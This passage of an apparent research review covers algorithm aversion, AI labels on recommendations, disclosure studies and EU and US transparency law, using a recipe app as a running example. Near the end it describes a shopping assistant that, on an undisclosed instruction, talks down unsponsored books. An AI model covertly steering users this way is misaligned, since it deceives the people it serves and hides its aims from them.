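*Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) pooled 286 effects from 46 experiments and describes an "intention bottleneck", where tourists judge AI neutrally but still don't choose it. The preference for humans was stronger for luxury and high-stakes travel. It weakened or reversed in standardised hotels and in embarrassing situations, where travellers may be glad not to be judged by a person.

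The bystander result does not always hold. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people whether answers to economics questions were correct and found no preference for answers labelled as coming from human economists over those labelled as coming from chatbots. But in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions labelled "ChatGPT-generated" as less relevant and less well worded, even though they rated the questions that AI had actually written as more relevant. The penalty was small, and all the average ratings were between 5.44 and 6.00 out of 7.

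Other evidence points the opposite way from the tourism result. *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?* (Jiang, 2025), a doctoral thesis on marketing and services, pooled 170 studies and found that AI reliably improved behavioural outcomes, while attitudes towards it were more fragile. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) considered only studies in which the human and the machine performed equally well. People thought the machine less competent and less likeable, but they relied on it and took risks with it about as much as they did with a human.

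A difference in procedure could reconcile many of these results. Some experiments let people choose between a human and a machine, while others assign them to one and observe what they do next. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* makes this distinction for emotional support, where most earlier studies had assigned people to a source. Its participants rated the AI's responses higher but still chose the human. Similarly, someone assigned to a chatbot may buy from it because the product is good, even though they would have picked a human assistant if given the choice.

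This explanation has exceptions. Most applicants in the job interview experiment chose the AI interviewer when given the option. It also can't fully explain the behavior of the students who received a job email, since each saw only one source and the AI label still reduced their clicks.

### How old the pooled evidence is

Most of the pooled studies predate current AI systems. The newest study pooled by Qin and colleagues dates from 2022, and the pools of Zehnle and colleagues and of Gelbrich and colleagues end in 2023. Few participants can have used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

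The preference for humans was already shrinking. In the studies pooled by Zehnle and colleagues, the average effect went from −0.42 for studies from 2015–2019 to −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards, with negative values favouring humans. The effect on judgements such as competence rose from −0.51 before 2010 to 0.02 from 2020 onwards, but feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured humans. People had apparently stopped thinking of machines as less competent while still preferring humans, which would produce something like the bottleneck in tourism.

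Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that rate, their average gap of 0.15 would take seven or eight years to close. Neither analysis can show whether people changed or researchers began to study different tasks. By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* found lower acceptance in later studies, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, but it included few studies, and the larger studies also reported lower acceptance.

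Experiments from 2026 do not simply continue the trend. In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, participants trusted an AI adviser more than a human one by d = 0.92, which is above the prediction interval reported by Zehnle and colleagues. The AI wrote much fuller advice, so the difference in trust isn't a messenger effect. In *Label Over Logic?*, where only the label changed, people still rated the same fallacious comments much lower when the label named an AI rather than a human.

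The pooled analyses also share studies. Gelbrich and colleagues looked for studies in the reference lists of earlier meta-analyses, and well-known experiments tend to appear in every pooled analysis. When several analyses find a small preference for humans, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

Experiments on labels, advice, disclosure and field behaviour differ in what they compare the machine with and in what they ask people to do.

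| Kind of evidence | Usual comparison | Usual outcome measured | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label experiments | A human expert or editor | Ratings and intentions | Depends on the product and on how expert the human is |
| Advice experiments | Other participants, or one's own judgement | Revised estimates and bets | More weight on the algorithm than on other people, but less trust after it errs |
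| Disclosure tests | The same message without a source | Ratings and changes of opinion | Slightly lower ratings, often with no loss of persuasion |
| Field experiments | An unlabelled or human-labelled version | Clicks and purchases | From large losses to gains, depending on the service and the outcome |

Advice experiments look more favourable to machines than label experiments do, largely because the human advisers in them are usually ordinary participants. Advice experiments also use questions with numerical answers, where few people feel that their own case is special. Bailey and colleagues found that information about the adviser's quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. The weight was 0.32 for advisers described as poor, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those described as good.

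In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, the "algorithm" label raised the weight people gave the advice from 0.30 to 0.45, about as much as the difference between a poor and a good adviser. People may have read "algorithm" as a sign of quality, in a task where the alternative was the average guess of strangers. Naming a famous critic also signals quality, which would explain why machines lose to experts in label experiments even if people have no general dislike of machines.

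An AI label lowers ratings of a text but often leaves its influence unchanged. Disclosure tests and label experiments therefore seem to conflict, but they measure different outcomes. Readers can judge an argument for a policy by its reasons, but they have little except the source to go on when rating a headline's accuracy. In the experiment on policy messages by Gallegos and colleagues, the messages had an effect of nearly 10 points, and based on the confidence interval, the AI label reduced it by at most 2.89 points compared with the human label.

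Disclosure tests also differ in what people assume about the source of the unlabelled version. An AI label can matter most when people would otherwise assume the source is human. The students who received the job email seem to have assumed this, but the users of the campaign chatbot did not.

Field experiments report percentages, which makes them hard to compare with the pooled averages. A standard formula converts them, using the odds of an event (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't):

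d = ln(odds with the AI label / odds without it) × √3 / π

In the job email experiment, about 6.6% of students clicked under the AI label and 8.9% when the email gave no source. The odds are 0.071 and 0.098, which gives an odds ratio of 0.72 and a d of about −0.18. Although clicks fell by about a quarter, the effect is close to the small average in the meta-analyses. The 79.7% loss of sales after a chatbot identified itself corresponds to a d of −0.88 or lower, which is large but still within the prediction interval.

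The same conversion shows how much the outcome measure matters. In the car experiment by Choi and colleagues, users saw a balanced summary of reviews labelled "AI" or "Human Editor". The effect size d was about −0.5 for purchases and about 0.1 for dealer appointments, with positive values favouring the AI label. When the summary mentioned only strengths, d for purchases was about −0.1. These figures come from one site, one pair of labels and one period, yet they differ by up to three times the pooled average of 0.21.

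## What the evidence means for recommender interfaces

When a recommendation appears without a named source, users infer one. Students who got a job email without a source apparently assumed that the employer had picked them, and nearly everyone who talked to an unlabelled campaign chatbot knew that it was software. Jesse and Jannach similarly argue that no layout is entirely neutral, because the designer has to put the options in some order. Leaving out the source label is therefore also a design decision, and it leaves users with whatever they already believe about the source.

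### Acceptance or calibrated trust

The designer of a caption can try to get users to follow more recommendations, or to help them follow the right ones.

The case for the first aim is strongest when the system is good. In the admissions experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who bet on their own forecasts did worse than the model they had rejected, and a caption that persuaded them to use it would have earned them money. Jesse and Jannach describe a common assumption among researchers that good recommendations also benefit the provider in the long run, because users learn to trust them. They add that some providers build systems that weigh price and profit against what the user would like.

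Calibrated trust matters because even a good system makes bad recommendations. Suppose a recipe app makes 100 recommendations, 60 of which would suit the person who sees them, and users cook 30% of them regardless of quality. They cook 18 dishes they like and 12 they don't. If a flattering caption raises uptake to 40% for good and bad recommendations alike, they cook 24 dishes they like and 16 they don't. The caption helps users overall only if the harm from a bad dish is less than one and a half times the benefit of a good one.

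A more informative caption might raise uptake of the suitable dishes to 40% and lower uptake of the others to 20%. Users would then cook 24 good dinners and 8 bad ones, which is better for them than either of the other outcomes. But they would cook only 32 dishes, compared with 40 under the flattering caption, so an app designed to maximize the number of dishes cooked would use the flattering one.

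A caption that is the same for every item from one source cannot help users tell good items from bad ones. In the film experiment by Liao and colleagues, the "collaborative" label kept its advantage even when the films were bad. To help users tell them apart, a caption has to vary with the software's confidence, for example "Close to six soups you rated highly" for one dish and "A guess, because you haven't rated any soups" for another. The label experiments described so far did not test such captions.

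How much this matters depends on the stakes. Few people would object to an app that oversells a soup, but a caption that oversells a medicine can do harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that telling people they are dealing with an AI is meant to help them calibrate their trust and avoid relying on it too much.

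### What a designer can put in a caption

The simplest option is to name the true source. Doing so reduces sales only slightly when users already know they are dealing with software, and more when they thought they were dealing with a person. A large drop in sales, like the one Luo and colleagues found for telephone chatbots, therefore suggests that many earlier buyers had mistaken the software for a person. This gives the company a reason to keep the disclosure, though it will be tempted to remove it.

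When a caption could describe either the users or the items, the WeChat captions and their follow-ups suggest that a specialist community can expect to gain from mentioning its members. A general shop is safer describing the items, as in "Similar to the lentil curry you saved", because its customers may doubt that the others share their tastes.

Designers can also point to the user's own part in the result. Liao told Penn State that the interface should make this contribution explicit at every stage, and that a message about how the system chose its products would have "huge persuasive appeal", though that appeal might not depend on how well the system performs. This could undermine calibrated trust, because people who see themselves in a recommendation may check it less carefully. Giving users real control is safer, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that it also makes people more willing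 to use an imperfect algorithm. For example, if a mistaken recommendation is captioned "Because you gave dal five stars", the user could fix it by tapping the caption to remove that rating.

Telling users that a human reviewed an AI's recommendation has had mixed results. It removed the resistance to AI-selected chocolate but had no effect for medical advice, and for a notebook computer, a label naming both the human and the AI did worse than one naming the AI alone. Such labels can also easily overstate the human's role. An app with 200,000 daily users who each see ten recommendations makes two million a day, and a nutritionist who spent 30 seconds on each would get through 960 in an eight-hour shift. The same nutritionist could check a catalogue of 2,000 recipes, at ten minutes each, in about two months. The app could then truthfully tell every user "Our nutritionist checked this recipe",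 but almost never "Our nutritionist chose this for you".

A good explanation makes people more willing to accept a recommendation, but a language model can write an equally fluent one for a dish that doesn't suit the user. Explanations help users trust a recommendation to the right degree when they include something the user can check, such as the cooking time or the earlier rating behind the choice, and when they mention drawbacks. Mentioning drawbacks can cost the seller money, as it apparently did on the car site.

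The last option is to disclose commercial or persuasive intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence by showing people its instructions, whereas "Sponsored" labels and a general warning did much less to reduce the influence of a shopping assistant that talked down the unsponsored books. A useful disclosure therefore describes what the payment buys, as in "Brands pay us to show their recipes first" rather than just "Sponsored".

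Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The remedies worked on average, with an effect size of 0.23. This is close to the average preference for humans in the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues (0.21), so a typical remedy might roughly cancel a typical aversion, although researchers probably test remedies where aversion is stronger than usual. Remedies that changed the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55) than those aimed at the person or the algorithm itself.

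The remedies that Capogrosso and colleagues single out for future tests include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and framing the task as more objective. Both could raise acceptance of a poor algorithm as easily as of a good one. The first at least gives users some evidence, if the number is real. Framing dinner as an objective matter ("the optimal meal for your profile") would exploit the belief that machines are good at objective tasks, when users mostly want to know whether the food tastes good.

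### How much detail to give

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers respond when newsrooms disclose more or less about their use of AI. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute's campus and excluded six who overlooked a disclosure notice. Everyone first read four articles with no notice. In two further sessions, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and the other saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers could spend a token to see an article's original source, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

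| | No notice | One line | Full paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice did about as well as no notice. The paragraph-long notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, and the clearest drop in subscriptions came when it described heavy use of AI. That last result comes from four subscribers out of 18 people. Everyone saw the articles without a notice first, so boredom may also explain some of the decline. For lightly edited articles, the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, while the single line mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing. Readers may therefore have reacted to learning that the AI did more, not just to the longer notice.

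Even so, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the paragraph-long notice. Of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice, eight suggested adding an option to see more detail. The researchers recommend short notices, partly because they protect trust. A designer who wants calibrated trust could interpret the same results differently, since people who saw either notice checked sources more often. But in interviews, readers said they checked mainly out of interest in the topic, so the checking may not reflect much doubt. A short notice that expands into a fuller one suits both aims, though Prajod and colleagues did not test one.

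*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a much fuller form of credit in a prototype social media feed. Creators record which AI technique they used and why, attach source images and prompts, and mark the altered parts of a picture. Viewers can open the record, see how often the creator has disclosed AI use before, and compare the record with an automatic detector's result. Fifteen creators posted images about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and fifteen viewers judged nine such posts.

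In 26 of 135 judgements, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but distrusted the image. For one picture of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5, while trust in the picture averaged 1.73. One viewer said, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less." LeeYouk suggests this may be an appropriate result. A viewer who appreciates the creator's honesty but doubts that the scene took place has understood the disclosure correctly.

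The creators' records were less reliable. Nine of the fifteen classed an entirely AI-generated airstrike image as a simulated scene, and the rest chose something else, such as "visual enhancement". One creator ticked "audio cleanup" for three still images. The creators had no reason to deceive anyone, so their errors probably came from the form, and a longer form gives people more chances to make mistakes.

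The detector couldn't make up for this. It caught 35% of partly edited pictures and wrongly flagged 6% of genuine photographs. In a feed of 1,000 pictures where one in ten has AI edits, it would flag 35 edited pictures and 54 genuine ones, so most of its warnings would be false. A recommender system has an advantage because it can log why it picked an item. The caption can then draw on that log, so nobody has to remember or classify anything.

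### Four captions for one soup

Suppose a recipe app recommends lentil soup. The user may like similar dishes, the soup may be popular, or a lentil brand may have paid for the recommendation. Jesse and Jannach describe another possibility, in which the app has learned that the user likes unhealthy food, lists such dishes first, and highlights something healthier beside them. The app's designer is considering four captions for the recommendation.

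"Chosen by our nutritionist" has the best chance of raising ratings. In the financial experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, an expert label raised people's stated willingness to follow advice, and the pooled studies also favour experts. Whether more people would cook the soup is much less certain, because most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. A nutritionist is an authority on health more than on flavour, so the caption could make the soup seem healthier but less tasty, as the AI label did for cake, though that is a guess. The caption is honest only if a qualified nutritionist chose this soup. If software picked it from a list the nutritionist had approved, the honest caption is "Approved by our nutritionist".

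The WeChat results suggest that "People who cook like you also made this" would get more clicks than a caption about similar recipes. That prediction is reasonably safe for an app whose users feel they have something in common, but poor for one that serves both students and retired chefs. The caption is accurate only if the software compares people's cooking and the people it matched to the user made the soup, rather than just opening its page. Even then, the words "like you" add no information if 6% of similar cooks made the soup and 6% of all users did too. If 12% of similar cooks made it, twice the rate for all users, the words are informative.

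The evidence on the caption "Matched to your ratings by our software" is mixed. The analysis by Qin and colleagues suggests that people resist even capable AI when they want personal treatment, though few of the pooled results fit this case. Mentioning the user's ratings should reduce this resistance, and most app users assume that software makes the picks anyway. The caption will most likely make little difference compared with no caption, but the size and direction of any effect are uncertain. The caption is honest if the ratings determined the choice. For a new user with two ratings, the software will mostly recommend what is popular, so "Popular this week" would be accurate until the user has rated more items.

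A "Sponsored" label should make the users who notice it somewhat warier. Judging by the e-book experiment, the label probably won't cancel out an enthusiastic description, but it is much harder to predict how many fewer people will cook the soup. An honest caption discloses that somebody paid and preferably names them. Honesty also requires labeling every paid recipe, because users who see "Sponsored" on one soup may conclude that nobody paid for the others. LeeYouk cites an experiment with a similar effect, in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

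Two captions can also be true at once. Suppose 12 brands paid, and the software picked the soup because it was the closest of those 12 recipes to the user's ratings. "Matched to your ratings" would be accurate, but it would not show that the software chose from only 12 recipes. If one recipe in ten suits this user, there is a 28% chance (0.9 to the power of 12) that none of the 12 does. "Sponsored: the closest match among 12 paid recipes" is clumsier, but it gives the user information they could act on.

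### False messengers

Since a respected name can raise ratings without any change to the content, some companies will be tempted to invent one. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a syndicated supplement with a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which existed. The supplement's writer admitted using AI and failing to check the results. A food article in the same supplement quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist whom reporters could not trace. The writer was real, but readers had good reason to think a person had chosen the books, when AI had made up ten of them and the newspaper's name lent them authority.

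Other cases are deliberate. In December 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported finding hundreds of videos on TikTok and other platforms that used AI to make real doctors and academics appear to say things they had not said. The videos steered viewers towards a company's food supplements, though the company denied any connection with them. The videos relied on credibility the doctors had spent decades earning, and viewers had little except the face to judge by.

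Giving an AI recommender a fake human identity is also risky for the company. Disclosure hurt the most realistic AI influencers most, and being exposed reduces trust more than admitting AI use does. A realistic fake therefore benefits most from the people who will react worst when they find out. This risk deters only companies that expect to still be operating by then.

Companies can also exploit people's trust in machines. On the car site, the "AI-Generated" label apparently made people take a summary of reviews more seriously. A shop that put the same label on a manufacturer's text would make that text more persuasive without improving it. Ranking badges such as "Amazon's Choice" raise a similar problem because, as Jesse and Jannach point out, it isn't always clear that the highlighted item is the best one for the user.

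### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, but they are the fullest official reading of the article. They exclude recommender systems from this duty because users do not interact with them directly. An app that shows lentil soup in a list therefore does not have to tell users about AI under this rule. If the app's chatbot suggests the same soup, users must learn by the first exchange that it is an AI. Calling it an "assistant" or stating generally that the website uses AI is not enough.

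The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to situations where an average user would have almost no doubt that they are talking to a machine. It reasons that people may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. The campaign chatbot's users did recognise it, so in many chats the notice will repeat what people already know. The notice will matter more on the telephone or when a chatbot has a human profile picture.

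Article 50 also requires companies to label deep fakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people or things and would falsely seem authentic. The guidelines include people who could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic video of an invented nutritionist would need a label even if it resembled nobody alive. An AI-generated advertising picture that made a tin of soup look better than the real product would also need one. An invented nutritionist who appears only as a name under a recipe probably falls outside the article, because its rule on text covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. European consumer law covers that case, since it prohibits traders from misleading customers and posting fake consumer endorsements.

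The Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems on online platforms, which are services that publish content from their users. Under Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, why these lead to particular suggestions, and any options for changing them. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms need not disclose every parameter. Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The Act also requires platforms to mark advertisements and name whoever paid for them. An app that publishes only its own recipes is not an online platform, and most small companies are exempt.

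The two European laws differ on where platforms should inform users. The guidelines on the AI Act treat a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions as insufficient. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions why users see what they see, so a platform can comply without giving any reason in the feed's captions.

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose that a message comes from an AI, but federal law restricts false messengers. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials, including those attributed to people who don't exist, whether or not an AI wrote them. The Commission's endorsement guides, which advise on how it applies the general ban on deceptive practices, state that expert endorsers must have the expertise claimed and must have used it to evaluate the product. They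 also state that endorsers must disclose payments the audience would not expect. A brand's advertisement that credits a lentil soup to a nutritionist who never looked at it would conflict with the guides even if the nutritionist is real. In December 2025, New York passed a law that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers.

All these rules mainly cover whether the messenger is a machine, whether the person exists, and who paid. They rarely require a company to disclose what it has set up the messenger to do. The guidelines come closest in saying that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking or buying, should disclose whom they act for. But a shopping assistant could announce that it is an AI, name the shop it works for, mark the sponsored items, and still follow an undisclosed instruction to describe all other items without enthusiasm. The AI Act prohibits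 AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where these distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which would not include buying the wrong soup.

European law on political advertising goes further. Advertisers must name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, explain the main logic of the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose this law as a model for persuasive chatbots, which it does not currently cover. A broader change may come from the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations, but Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. In *The EU Promises Digital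 Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, lists manipulative design, influencer marketing and AI agents among the act's subjects, and argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users.

If companies had to disclose what their assistants are meant to do, they would write the disclosures themselves and could make them misleading. For example, a shop could describe an assistant that steers people towards sponsored books as one that "helps you discover new titles". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, so that somebody can compare them with the instructions the software received.
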